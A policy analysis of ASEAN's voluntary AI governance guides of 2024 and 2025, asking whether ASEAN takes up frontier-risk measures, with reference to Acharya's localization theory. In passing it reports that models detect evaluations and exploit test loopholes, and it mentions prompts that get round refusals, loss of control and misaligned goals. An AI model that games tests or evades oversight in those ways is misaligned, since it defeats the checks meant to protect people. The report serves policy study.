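# ASEAN's AI governance guides and Indonesia's response to frontier-risk agendas

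## How ASEAN makes rules, and what a frontier-risk agenda asks for

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is a regional organisation of eleven states that now covers all of Southeast Asia. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded it in 1967. Its governments have agreed two voluntary guides on artificial intelligence (AI), a general one in 2024 and one on generative AI in 2025. Indonesia, the largest member, has also drafted two presidential regulations on AI, but its president had not signed them as of late November 2026.

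Okolo and Raji (2026) point out in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that the companies leading AI research are mainly in the United States and China. Do Southeast Asian governments act on the catastrophic risks of the most capable models, or leave those risks to the countries where the developers work? The answer depends partly on what ASEAN can decide and partly on what counts as acting.

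### Eleven members and no majority vote

The ASEAN Charter sets out ASEAN's working rules. The members' leaders signed it in Singapore in November 2007, and it came into force in December 2008. Timor-Leste, the newest member, joined on 26 October 2025, fourteen years after it applied, according to ASEAN's *Forging a New Era* (2025).

Article 20 of the ASEAN Charter (ASEAN, 2007) makes "consultation and consensus" the basic principle of decision-making. The Charter's articles don't define consensus, but in practice a text passes only if no member objects. A government can therefore let through a text it doesn't much like, but any one of the eleven members can block a text it can't accept. If consensus fails, the ASEAN Summit may decide how to reach the decision, but the Summit is a twice-yearly meeting of the same states' heads of state or government.

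Under a formula called "ASEAN Minus X", members that are ready can carry out a commitment while the rest wait. Article 21 of the Charter allows this only for economic commitments, and only if members agree by consensus to use it. A digital-trade agreement could qualify, but a joint duty on AI developers that governments framed as a security measure probably could not.

The other relevant rule is non-interference. Under Article 2, members undertake to respect each other's sovereignty and stay out of each other's internal affairs. Even without the consensus requirement, a regional AI inspector with the power to demand tests inside a member state would be hard to reconcile with this commitment.

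Equality between members also shapes the money. They pay equal annual contributions to the operating budget of the ASEAN Secretariat in Jakarta, so a regional testing laboratory on that budget would cost Timor-Leste as much as Singapore. (ASEAN does have separate pots for projects, among them a fund for digital work.)

AI falls mostly to the ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting, which is held once a year. It is one of the "sectoral ministerial bodies" that the ASEAN Charter places below the Summit, each responsible for a field of policy. It first met in 2001 as a meeting of telecommunications ministers and took its present name in 2019, according to ASEAN's *Major Sectoral Bodies/Committees*. Senior officials prepare its work, supported by a Working Group on AI Governance. The joint statement from the ministers' January 2026 meeting in Hanoi describes the senior officials' meeting as the lead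 body for coordinating and advising on AI, and the two guides as the basis for the working group's activities (ASEAN, 2026).

### Guidance, declarations and treaties

The digital ministers can put their names to texts of very different legal weight.

ASEAN's guides recommend conduct but create no legal duty or penalty for member states or companies. In the Hanoi statement, for example, ministers noted recommendations from a dialogue with the AI industry that were designed as "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks". Each member could choose actions to suit its own priorities, institutions and level of technology.

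A declaration is a joint political statement by ministers or leaders of what their governments intend to do. The *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (ASEAN, 2026), which the ministers adopted at the same meeting, is typical. Under point 8, they agreed to deepen cooperation on AI by harmonising policy and "strengthening collective safety efforts", through means that include sharing good practice and setting up sandboxes, which are controlled trials under a regulator's supervision. Point 8 sets no deadline, budget or penalty. The Centre for International Law in Singapore, which keeps a database of ASEAN texts, lists the declaration's entry into force as "Not Applicable". A government that neglected the declaration might embarrass itself in front of its neighbours, but it would not be breaking a treaty.

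ASEAN can also bind its members by treaty. Every member signed the ASEAN Charter and then ratified it under its own internal rules, and it took effect thirty days after the Secretary-General received the tenth ratification. From then on, members had to take "all necessary measures", including domestic legislation, to implement it. The ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a digital-trade agreement that members signed in November 2026, is also a binding treaty. When the digital ministers made its conclusion a priority for 2025, ASEAN called it a "legally binding agreement".

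Moving from guidance to a treaty makes a real difference, but a smaller one than the legal labels suggest. A text's title doesn't settle its legal force, since Article 52 of the ASEAN Charter lists declarations alongside treaties and protocols. Readers have to check the wording and whether states must ratify the text. Binding texts are also weakly enforced. A serious breach of the Charter goes to the ASEAN Summit, and the Charter doesn't exclude the accused member's own leader from the decision. Economic agreements are better enforced because they have their own dispute settlement procedure.

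### Frontier risk and the agenda built around it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. In this report, frontier risk means the risk of severe harm from such a model. The harm could come from misuse, such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or from loss of control, where people can no longer reliably stop or correct the system.

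This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "AI risk". It excludes biased hiring software, privacy breaches, fake videos of politicians and lost jobs, however serious they are. It is also somewhat narrower than the "emerging risks" at the frontier of capability described in the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Those include AI-made scams and effects on employment as well as weapons and loss of control.

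What the frontier-risk agenda asks of governments comes down to five things.

- Tests for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators give a model tasks that stand in for harmful work, such as finding a way into a computer system, and measure how far it gets or how much it helps a person. This has become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often tell a test apart from real use, and exploit loopholes in the test, so that a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.
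- Thresholds tied to safeguards. Developers or governments fix a level of capability in advance and settle what must follow if a model reaches it. People in the field call this an "if-then" commitment. Something like it happened in 2025, when several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices to develop biological weapons.
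- Public testing bodies, usually under the name of AI safety institute. Their purpose is to give a government its own staff who can test a model, or at least judge a company's account of its tests. Britain's is the AI Security Institute.
- Incident reporting. Developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) tell a public authority when a model has caused serious harm or nearly did, so that others can guard against the same failure.
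- Duties on developers. The law obliges the companies to do some or all of this, where before they only promised it.

Most of this was still voluntary in early 2026. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, but say only "a few jurisdictions" had begun to turn such practices into legal requirements. A Southeast Asian government that imposes no duty on frontier developers is therefore not unusual.

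The agenda took international form at a series of summits. The first, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, produced a declaration that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", and leaders there commissioned the reports that Bengio chairs. Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in 2026. By then the summit's title had changed from "Safety" to "Impact", and the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, in a foreword to the 2026 report, tied AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and fair access to computing power. Southeast Asia took part too, with Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore among the states that nominated experts to advise Bengio's team.

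The Bletchley Declaration also covered human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so a government could sign it and then work on the parts it already cared about.

### Acharya's theory of localization

*How Ideas Spread* (2004), by the political scientist Amitav Acharya, uses ASEAN to develop a theory of why some foreign norms take hold in a region and others fail. Much earlier work had assumed that outsiders teach a good universal norm and locals accept or resist it. This habit of thought persists outside universities. Frost, in *Whose Ideas Matter?*, a review of Acharya's later book on the same theme, remarks that many Western policymakers assume globalization will spread majority voting and formal dispute settlement.

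Acharya's alternative is localization, in which local actors rework a foreign idea until it fits their own beliefs and practices. He took the concept from historians of early Southeast Asia. Rulers there borrowed Hindu ideas of kingship because those ideas raised their authority, but they trimmed them and attached them to the older belief in a ruler's own spiritual energy.

He expects localization under four conditions:

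1. The existing local order is still strong and legitimate in some respects, though people have come to find other parts of it discredited or inadequate to new problems.
2. Willing and credible local advocates exist, whom their peers don't regard as agents of outsiders.
3. The foreign norm can attach to some existing local norm, so that it adds to the local order and doesn't replace it.
4. Borrowing brings wider recognition to local norms and institutions.

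Acharya tested this on two proposals that ASEAN faced in the 1990s. The first was "cooperative security". Soviet, Canadian and Australian leaders wanted an Asian counterpart to the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, whose members had accepted binding military transparency and inspections. ASEAN governments were wary. A network of think tanks from the region then dropped the legal obligations and the link to domestic politics, but kept the principle that rivals should talk within one forum. The resulting ASEAN Regional Forum first met in 1994. Its measures were voluntary, it had no secretariat, and ASEAN set the pace.

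In 1998 Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, made the second proposal, "flexible engagement", which would have let members comment on each other's domestic affairs when these had effects across borders. It directly challenged non-interference, which still had strong support. Pitsuwan had few allies, and his peers thought he was promoting a Western programme. He dropped the term within months. ASEAN later set up an informal peer review of members' economies and a three-minister team for political crises, but Acharya calls the crisis team a "paper instrument" whose mandate excluded internal affairs.

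The two cases are evidence against the rival explanation that ASEAN does what powerful outsiders want. ASEAN set up the security forum despite initial opposition from the United States, and it rejected flexible engagement, which was closer to Western preferences.

Acharya's conditions are better read as expectations than as a law, because he matched them to only two cases, whose outcomes he already knew. Both cases also concern how states behave towards each other, whereas frontier risk starts with products that private companies make, mostly outside Southeast Asia.

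Even so, Acharya's account suggests that ASEAN would borrow the cooperative and voluntary parts of the frontier-risk agenda and drop the coercive ones. Some parts fit existing regional norms. One of the Charter's stated purposes is to keep Southeast Asia free of nuclear weapons and "all other weapons of mass destruction", and testing whether a model helps to make a biological weapon would serve that purpose. Incident reporting resembles what the members already do in cybersecurity. ASEAN noted in Hanoi that all of them have been on a shared platform for information about cyber threats since May 2025. Adopting parts of the agenda could also bring ASEAN prestige, and it said in the Hanoi declaration that it wanted a stronger "collective voice in global AI governance". Binding duties with cross-border inspection have no comparable regional norm to support them. Acharya adds that localization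 can, over a long time, open the way to deeper change, though it need not.

### Four signs of action on frontier risk

A government can take up the agenda by acting on frontier risk, adapt it by redirecting the agenda's tools to a local priority such as online scams, or set it aside by leaving it out or putting it off. This scale is the report's own; neither ASEAN nor Acharya uses it. Official language is a poor guide to which response a government has chosen, because nearly every AI policy now contains the word "safety". Four things an outsider can check are more useful.

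1. The government names the risk. An official text mentions help with weapons, severe cyberattacks or loss of control. "Emerging AI opportunities and risks", the phrase in the Hanoi declaration, is too vague to count.
2. It makes a body responsible for that risk, with a mandate that one can look up.
3. It funds testing capacity, meaning staff, computing power and access to the models.
4. It imposes a duty on those who develop or deploy the models, with some consequence for ignoring it.

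A policy can list many risks without covering frontier risks. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy has four categories of risk: environmental, system-level (such as bias), structural (such as unemployment), and risks to African values. In Okolo and Raji's summary, none of the four is about weapons or loss of control.

Some signs also take more commitment than others. A government can name a risk in a paragraph, and a new body can amount to little, as ASEAN's crisis team shows. Testing capacity costs money every year, and imposing a legal duty loses a government some goodwill with the companies. So a government counts as taking up the agenda if it has named a frontier risk and has either funded tests or imposed a duty aimed at it. It counts as adapting the agenda if it has the characteristic tools (a safety institute, model tests, capability thresholds, incident reports) but applies them to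 other harms. Otherwise it has set the agenda aside, even if it has named a frontier risk and promised to return to it.

These labels don't exactly match Acharya's theory. He holds that pruning a foreign norm must leave its core intact. A voluntary ASEAN programme that tested whether models could help people make weapons would be a localized version of the agenda, but it would count here as "taking up". A "safety institute" that looked only at scams would count as "adapting", even though it would drop the agenda's core.

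Setting aside a frontier-risk proposal is not always a mistake. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. The scale covers only what a government has done, not whether it was wise.

Consider two hypothetical states. State A punishes deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people) with up to ten years in prison. It requires companies to label AI-made content and has a special police unit to enforce the law, but none of its officials has said anything about dangerous capabilities. State B has no AI statute. Its science ministry has said in writing that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and make pathogens, and it pays for a laboratory where forty people test frontier models for both risks, by agreement with the developers.

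| Sign | State A | State B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names a frontier risk | No | Yes |
| Makes a body responsible for it | No (the police unit handles deepfakes) | Yes, the laboratory |
| Funds testing capacity | No | Yes |
| Imposes a duty concerning it | No (the duties concern fake content) | No |
| Result | Setting aside | Taking up |

State A is far stricter on most measures of regulation, with a statute, enforcement and long prison sentences. But a model that refused to imitate politicians and gave a novice competent help with a pathogen would comply with all of its rules. State A regulates what people do with AI output but never examines what a model can do, which is what frontier risk depends on. State A also doesn't count as adapting, because its deepfake law borrows nothing from the frontier-risk agenda. It would count if it opened an AI safety institute to test deepfake detectors.

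State B would notice the dangerous model, or at least has people whose job is to look, but it couldn't do much about it. The laboratory needs the developer's consent to get access, and no law lets the ministry delay a release. State B also has no special remedy for someone whose face appears in a fake video, so one could reasonably prefer to live in State A.

The scale arguably overrates State B, because it measures spending on tests and not their quality. Published results would help an outsider judge that quality. State A's gap is simpler, since one modest laboratory with a written mandate to test whether AI models help with weapons would change its result, even though another ten statutes on fake content would not.

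## The 2024 guide: voluntary advice for organisations that use AI

The *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* is mostly a management manual for organisations that design, build or use AI systems. Only two short chapters near the end are for governments. A company that follows the guide will have decided who is responsible for its AI, filled in a risk form, checked its data for bias and told its customers that they are dealing with an AI system. ASEAN didn't ask companies to test whether their models could help someone attack a power grid.

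The guide grew out of the *ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2025* (ASEAN, 2021), a plan for the region's digital economy. One of the plan's several dozen "enabling actions", number 2.7, proposed a regional policy to provide best-practice guidance on AI governance and ethics. ASEAN doesn't seem to have treated this as urgent, since the masterplan's timetable covers only the actions that ASEAN rated as highly important, and 2.7 isn't among them. The digital ministers endorsed the finished guide in Singapore on 2 February 2024, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*.

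The guide is voluntary, and ASEAN says it does not "replace or supersede any existing or upcoming laws". An Indonesian bank that follows it fully must still comply with Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law of 2022. ASEAN encourages national authorities to consult the guide when they write their own policies. It also calls the guide a "living document" for ASEAN bodies to review periodically, but sets no date.

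### Seven principles and four components

ASEAN starts with seven principles.

- Transparency and explainability: people should know when an AI system is in use and get an understandable account of its decisions.
- Fairness and equity: the system shouldn't make existing discrimination worse, and deployers should test it regularly for bias.
- Security and safety: deployers should protect the system from attack, reduce known risks to the people around it and let a human step in when it makes an unsafe decision.
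- Human-centricity: the system should benefit people and not manipulate them.
- Privacy and data governance: organisations should handle personal data lawfully and control who has access to it.
- Accountability and integrity: people answer for the system's decisions and correct its errors.
- Robustness and reliability: the system should perform consistently and cope with errors and unexpected inputs.

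"Security" here covers protecting the AI system from hackers, but not protecting other people from hackers who use the system. The closest ASEAN comes to addressing such misuse is a sentence under human-centricity against using AI for malicious purposes.

The guide then sets out four components for putting the principles into practice. Under internal governance, an organisation decides who is responsible for what. It can set up an ethics committee or extend its existing risk committee, and it can refer riskier systems to a body with more authority. At Aboitiz Group, a Philippine conglomerate and one of the guide's six case studies, a management committee must vet all AI-related processes and decisions. ASEAN accepts that a small company may lack the staff for a committee and suggests that it focus on managing the risks.

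The component on human involvement is about how much of each decision to leave to the machine. ASEAN distinguishes three arrangements:

1. Human-in-the-loop. The system only recommends and a person decides, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis after seeing a model's prediction.
2. Human-over-the-loop. The system acts, but a person supervises and can take over, like a driver who keeps both hands on the wheel of a self-driving car.
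3. Human-out-of-the-loop. The system acts alone and nobody can override it. ASEAN's example is an algorithm that recommends products to shoppers.

To choose how much control people should have over an AI system, the organisation rates the probability and severity of harm. If both are low, the risk is minimal and the system can run with little intervention. If either is high, the risk is high and people should control the system tightly. Medium-risk systems get full or supervisory human control, depending on the system and the industry. The organisation can also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether a human could realistically take part, since nobody can approve each trade in high-speed trading. ASEAN gives no numbers for "high" or "low" and lets each sector define harm.

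ASEAN recommends human-in-the-loop for systems where harm would be both severe and highly probable. Systems that are unlikely to cause harm but could cause an enormous amount also count as high risk, but ASEAN doesn't specify which of the three arrangements they need. Frontier risks fall into this gap. ASEAN also warns that human review can turn into "rubber stamping", where someone who has approved a long run of correct outputs stops checking and approves a wrong one.

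Operations management, the longest component, covers defining the problem, collecting data, modelling, analysing the results, deployment and monitoring. Before collecting any data, deployers should assess the risks of foreseeable uses, "including the potential for accidental or malicious misuse", and plan how to reduce them. They should check that the data represent the people the system will serve, test the system on unexpected inputs, keep records and watch for falling accuracy after deployment. Gojek, an Indonesian platform for transport, deliveries and payments, tests its models against fixed benchmarks before release to catch bad versions before they hurt customers.

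On stakeholder communication, the guide advises deployers to disclose that they use AI, give people a way to complain and consider letting them opt out. If a fully automated decision could affect someone significantly, a human should be able to review it. A deployer that buys its system from a developer can use the contract to require the developer to supply the information needed for this communication.

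### The risk form applied to a loan-approval model

Suppose a bank in Manila wants a model to decide on small-business loans. It gets 10,000 applications a month, and 8,000 of the applicants would repay. In trials the model wrongly refuses 5% of those 8,000, which would be 400 people a month. Each of them loses the chance to buy stock or a delivery motorbike. This is a real harm, but the bank can put it right if it finds out soon enough.

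Two competent risk officers could disagree about whether this is medium or high risk, because ASEAN sets no cut-off. A sensible bank might let the model approve clear cases while staff monitor the results (human-over-the-loop). It might then send every proposed refusal to a loan officer (human-in-the-loop), which would also give refused applicants the human review that ASEAN recommends.

The bank then turns to Annex A, the guide's risk assessment template. It has 39 questions, each with an empty box for the answer and most with some suggestions. The 16 questions about data and bias are useful here. One is whether the data represent the people the bank will serve. The bank's past borrowers were mostly salaried city workers, so it has hardly any records of market traders. It can collect more, or test the model separately on traders before relying on it. For the question on explaining a prediction,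 the guide gives a sample answer elsewhere, which is to tell the applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if their average debt had been 15% lower.

The form suits this case because the bank knows what the model is for and whom it could hurt, and can count its mistakes. The form's weakness is that no answer to its 39 questions obliges the bank to delay the model, and the bank never has to show the form to anyone outside it.

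### The same form applied to a model that can hack

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur sells access to a general-purpose model as an office assistant, and the model can also find unknown flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. The guide does not cover generative models, but the company could still fill in Annex A.

| Annex A question | Loan model | Model with hacking skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
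| 1.1 Clear purpose | Faster decisions on small-business loans | Only a loose one, because customers choose the tasks |
| 3.1 Probability and severity of harm | The bank can estimate both from past loans | Both depend on who uses the model and against whom, and the form has no method for estimating them |
| 3.2 Level of human involvement | A loan officer reviews refusals | A customer decides what to do with each output, but the customer may be the attacker |
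| 3.4 Taking control or shutting down safely | Go back to loan officers | Possible if the company hosts the model, impossible for copies that others have downloaded |
| 4.1 to 4.16 Data and bias | Reveal the missing market traders | Answerable if the developer discloses its data, but nearly irrelevant to hacking |
| 4.19 Robustness | Try unusual applications | Try prompts designed to get round the model's refusals |

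Question 3.1 is worded too narrowly, because it covers harm only to "users or developers and deployers of the AI system". That excludes a hospital that never used the model but whose records an attacker used it to lock. A careful company would probably still think of the hospital, because the suggestions beside the question include listing external stakeholders, and question 5.1 covers everyone the system may affect. But the form has nothing on how to measure what the model can do to the hospital.

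The guide's question about human involvement does not address misuse because it treats the human as a safeguard against the machine's errors. When someone misuses a model, the human is the source of the risk. For example, an attacker who asks a model for an exploit, reads it and decides to run it clearly counts as a human in the loop.

Robustness doesn't help much either, since it means that a system works as intended under difficult conditions. Robustness testing could usefully show that trick prompts get past a model's refusals, but a model that writes working exploits every time would also count as robust.

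The form does better on loss of control. If the model acts on its own inside a company's network, the right questions are who is watching it and how they would shut it down, although supervisors may not notice in time that anything is wrong.

The guide's operations chapter advises organisations to assess "malicious misuse", but Annex A has no question about it. Adding one about what a malicious person could do with the system that they couldn't do without it would fill the largest gap in the text, though the company would still need people able to find the answer.

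### Traditional AI, and the puzzle of "dual-use"

ASEAN limits the guide to "traditional AI", a term that is missing from its list of definitions and explained only by a later contrast with generative AI. Traditional systems mainly recommend, filter and predict, while generative ones produce new text, images or audio. The guide therefore covers loan models and fraud detectors but excludes chatbots and practically all frontier models, because they are generative. This limit does more than any other part of the text to keep frontier risk out of the guide.

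The guide doesn't apply it consistently. One of its six case studies is about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Singapore's National AI Office requires government teams that build products on such models to get approval before testing those products with outsiders and again before full release. For products open to the public, it suggests paying people to find flaws and having testers attack the system. These measures are closer to the tools of the frontier-risk agenda than anything in Annex A, although teams need no approval for internal experiments.

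The guide is also limited to "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications". This wording leaves unclear whether the guide covers dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. It excludes them if "non-" applies to "dual-use" as well as "military", but includes them if "non-" applies only to "military". ASEAN repeats the sentence but never explains it. *From Paper to Practice* (Fong 2024), an analysis for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, copies the ambiguous phrase in its summary and later describes the guide as being for "non-military and commercial uses", omitting dual-use.

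Excluding dual-use systems would have the odd result of removing a good deal of ordinary commercial AI from the guide's scope. For example, the software that lets a farm drone recognise crops could also help a military drone recognise vehicles. A general-purpose model that can hack would also be excluded, even if ASEAN extended the guide to generative AI. If the guide includes dual-use systems, such a model could be covered once ASEAN lifted the "traditional AI" limit, but its developer would find no advice on dangerous capabilities, so the two readings differ little for frontier risk. I would expect a guide meant to cover dual-use systems to include advice on them, so the lack of any slightly favours exclusion.

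### What ASEAN borrowed and what it dropped

Most of the guide's structure comes from the second edition of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework (2020), which has the same four components under the same headings and the same three arrangements for human involvement. ASEAN acknowledges that it adapted Annex A from the framework's companion self-assessment guide. Three of the six case studies are also Singaporean.

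ASEAN also cites texts from three bodies outside the region. The guide's definition of an AI system closely follows the one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Its seven principles overlap heavily with the seven requirements in the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines, and both lists include "privacy and data governance". ASEAN split the EU's requirement on robustness and safety into two principles. It dropped the requirement on social and environmental well-being, and covers that subject mainly through advice on saving energy and protecting jobs.

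The guide's larger omission is rights. The EU grounded its guidelines in fundamental rights, and the 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the United Nations' educational and cultural agency, puts human rights at the centre and rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. The ASEAN guide refers to "human-centred values" and lists no forbidden applications. The EU guidelines also contain a short, guarded passage on longer-term concerns about AI, including unlikely events with very large effects. These concerns are closer to frontier risk, and the ASEAN guide has no equivalent passage.

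ASEAN added some regional content to the guide. It advises deployers to take into account that a product acceptable in one member state may offend people in another, and to train systems on enough data in local languages.

Acharya's theory of localization fits the 2024 guide fairly well. Singapore was a credible advocate from within the region, and ASEAN left out the parts of the foreign texts that would have set standards for how governments treat their citizens. The guide's voluntary status wasn't a local adaptation, though, because Singapore's framework was already voluntary and the OECD, UNESCO and EU texts weren't binding either.

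### Recommendations to governments

The chapter for national policymakers has five recommendations:

- train workers and students in AI skills and ethics;
- support start-ups with grants, government data and easier access to investors;
- fund research, including research on the cybersecurity of AI;
- help businesses adopt tools that test for bias or explain a model's decisions;
- teach the public about AI's benefits and risks, disinformation among them.

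These measures are largely meant to increase the use of AI in the economy and people's trust in it. A government could carry out all five without testing models for dangerous capabilities or collecting reports of serious incidents.

ASEAN proposed a working group on AI governance, a version of the guide for generative AI, and a collection of examples from organisations that apply the guide. Superamanian (2026), of the ASEAN Secretariat, dates the working group to March 2024, a month after the ministers endorsed the guide. The group's tasks include following new developments and recommending updates.

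ASEAN also outlined what the generative-AI guide should cover, naming six risks: convincing mistakes, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, copyright infringement, leaks of private data, and bias inherited from training data. Fraud comes closest to a frontier risk. ASEAN notes that AI removes the spelling mistakes that used to give away phishing emails, and phishing can begin a serious cyberattack, but ASEAN's concern here is deception. It doesn't discuss help with weapons, loss of control, or models that break into systems themselves.

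The 2024 guide sets the frontier-risk agenda aside, because it shows none of the four signs of action: it names no frontier risk, makes no body responsible for one, creates no testing capacity and imposes no duty. This is partly because ASEAN planned the guide before ChatGPT and said it would leave generative AI for its next project.

### Evidence that anyone uses the guide

The guide's six case studies are mostly not evidence that organisations have used it, because ASEAN published them in the guide and they describe what organisations were already doing. Singapore's education ministry had announced its adaptive learning system under a 2019 national strategy. UCARE.AI, a Singaporean start-up that predicts hospital bills, aligned its practices with Singapore's Model Framework. The accounting and consulting firm EY has its own principles, which the case study describes as "aligned" with ASEAN's.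 The cases do show that companies can follow the advice, at least if they have data scientists and compliance staff.

Smaller firms may find the guide harder to follow. Fong points out that such rules cost large companies more in total but small ones more per employee, and that small firms may have to hire consultants for work that a large company does in-house. She suggests phasing in the safeguards according to risk, with tax breaks or matching grants for training. She also cites a Cisco survey that rated Indonesian, Vietnamese and Thai firms as better prepared for AI than Singaporean ones. The survey covered only organisations with at least 500 employees and relied on managers' own opinions, so it doesn't show whether a small firm could complete Annex A.

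The evidence that the guide influenced governments is suggestive at best. In mid-2024 Fong counted four ASEAN members with specific AI governance policies (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) and found that their approaches partly matched the guide. The guide was only months old, so the match hardly shows that it influenced them. Fong listed Brunei among the countries with no such policy, but ASEAN's *Digital Outlook* (2026), which uses data collected before October 2025, lists an "AI Governance Guide" for Brunei. Brunei may well have drawn on the ASEAN guide, but the table in the *Digital Outlook* doesn't give the origins of national policies.

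The clearest users of the guide are ASEAN's own bodies. Officials created the working group on the guide's recommendation, and the *Responsible AI Roadmap* for 2025 to 2030 (ASEAN, 2025) cites it. The planned ASEAN AI Safety Network will also use it as one of its guiding texts, according to Weekly Echo's *Malaysia champions ASEAN AI Safety Network for safer, innovative regional AI ecosystem*. It is much harder to establish how many companies have filled in Annex A, since ASEAN doesn't ask them to register or report.

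## The 2025 generative-AI guide and what it says about frontier risks

ASEAN's digital ministers launched the *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI* in Thailand on 17 January 2025, according to Chambers' *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics Covering Generative AI Released*. The new guide supplements the 2024 guide and adds a page on frontier risks, where ASEAN names biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control. Hardly any of the recommendations that follow are about those risks.

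The Working Group on AI Governance led the drafting, according to *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, a page from IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator. All ten ASEAN members at the time took part. The only outside adviser that ASEAN names is Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture is also the subject of one of the guide's four case studies and the source of its headline economic figure, an estimate that generative AI could be worth nearly S$6 trillion to the Asia-Pacific region through 2038. Accenture sells AI services, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

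### Advice for ASEAN itself

The 2024 guide was mostly for organisations that build or use AI, with a short chapter of recommendations to governments. The 2025 guide is for "ASEAN policymakers", but ASEAN addresses its chapter of recommendations only to regional policymakers "at the ASEAN level" and adds that recommendations to national policymakers "are not included in this exercise".

The guide directs its advice to ASEAN rather than to member states. This limits what the recommendations could achieve, because member states can license, inspect or fine developers and ASEAN can't.

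In the conclusion, ASEAN adds to the confusion by recommending that member states apply the guide's recommendations "on a voluntary basis". It's hard to see how they would. If the recommendation is that ASEAN should convene researchers, an Indonesian ministry can send someone to the meeting, but it has nothing to apply at home.

The new guide offers companies less that is new. ASEAN keeps the 2024 guide's definitions and practices in force and says the practices are still relevant to generative AI, which largely removes the old limit to "traditional AI". The company in Kuala Lumpur whose office assistant can also hack would therefore have a reason to fill in Annex A, the 2024 risk form. But the form hasn't changed, so it still has no question about what a malicious customer could do with the model. The new guide does contain some useful descriptions of industry practice, including red teaming,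 in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and filters on what users type and what the model returns.

### Six present risks and nine policy areas

The guide focuses mainly on the six risks ASEAN listed in 2024, including convincing mistakes and inherited bias. It describes them as "present-term risks with well-documented occurrence and mitigations" and says that industry and society are already dealing with many generative-AI risks effectively.

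That was optimistic, because the existence of a mitigation evidently doesn't mean that it works. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports on a review by a Stanford-convened panel, which found that fake intimate images made without consent increased by 1,600% between 2023 and 2025. Losses from internet crime in the United States rose 26% in a year to almost $21 billion in 2025, and the panel attributes much of the increase to AI.

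ASEAN then sets out nine policy areas, with fourteen recommendations between them:

- Accountability: hold forums on how developers, cloud providers, deployers and users should share responsibility.
- Data: pool datasets in regional languages and bring rules on personal data closer together.
- Trusted development and deployment: write guidelines on safety practices and on what developers should disclose to deployers, rather like the ingredients label on food.
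- Incident reporting: agree on what counts as an incident and how to record it.
- Testing and assurance: develop regional benchmarks and a list of preferred testing tools.
- Security: encourage rewards for people who find flaws, exchange information about attacks, and write guidelines on secure design.
- Content provenance: share methods, such as digital watermarks, for identifying AI-made material.
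- Safety and alignment research: exchange findings and choose regional priorities. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.)
- AI for public good: collect good examples and teach the public about the technology.

The guide's nine headings match those of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI (2024), which ASEAN lists among its sources. As with the 2024 guide, ASEAN drew on ideas from outside the region largely as Singapore had presented them.

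These areas include mild forms of three of the five parts of the frontier-risk agenda: model tests, incident reporting, and public safety institutes, which ASEAN mentions under research. The other two, thresholds and duties on developers, are missing. This roughly fits Acharya's theory of localization, since ASEAN kept the cooperative parts and dropped the ones with consequences. The guide's reading list, which ASEAN says is incomplete, has a similar gap. It includes two documents from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 but not the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies promised at the same summit to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

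### A page "for Future Consideration"

Section 2.2, "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration", fills one page. ASEAN asks policymakers to be "cognisant" of frontier risks so that they can respond well to later advances. It defines these risks as "potential long-term impacts" that scholars have identified, concerning "the use, controllability, and value-alignment of highly advanced Gen AI systems".

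The main concern about use is that people could get dangerous information from AI systems, such as how to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or powerful explosives. ASEAN says malicious people might then, for example, create biological weapons or carry out effective cyberattacks. This language is plain for an ASEAN text and directly addresses frontier risk.

But the same paragraph continues with scams, fraud and deepfake pornography. Deepfakes and fraud are also among the six "present-term" risks, and the only difference ASEAN gives is that advanced systems could increase the scale and sophistication of scams. Privacy is also listed as both a present and a long-term risk. So the two groups aren't divided by kind of harm, and in places they hardly differ.

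On controllability, ASEAN reports that experts disagree about "when and whether AI could become fully autonomous and independent of human constraint". It adds that there is "broad consensus" that existing systems can't do this, and that scientists still debate how plausible such scenarios are and how hard they would be to prevent.

ASEAN cites no source for the consensus. The most likely source in its reading list is the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which Bengio's team wrote for the Seoul summit. It reported "broad agreement among AI experts" that known systems posed no significant risk of loss of control, because their capabilities were limited. If that was the source, the consensus was eight months old when ministers launched the guide.

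ASEAN treats misalignment as a more distant risk, "in the longer term". It describes systems that improve themselves, work without oversight and "pursue such goals in a way that harms human interests". No earlier sentence mentions any goals, so the drafters may have cut something.

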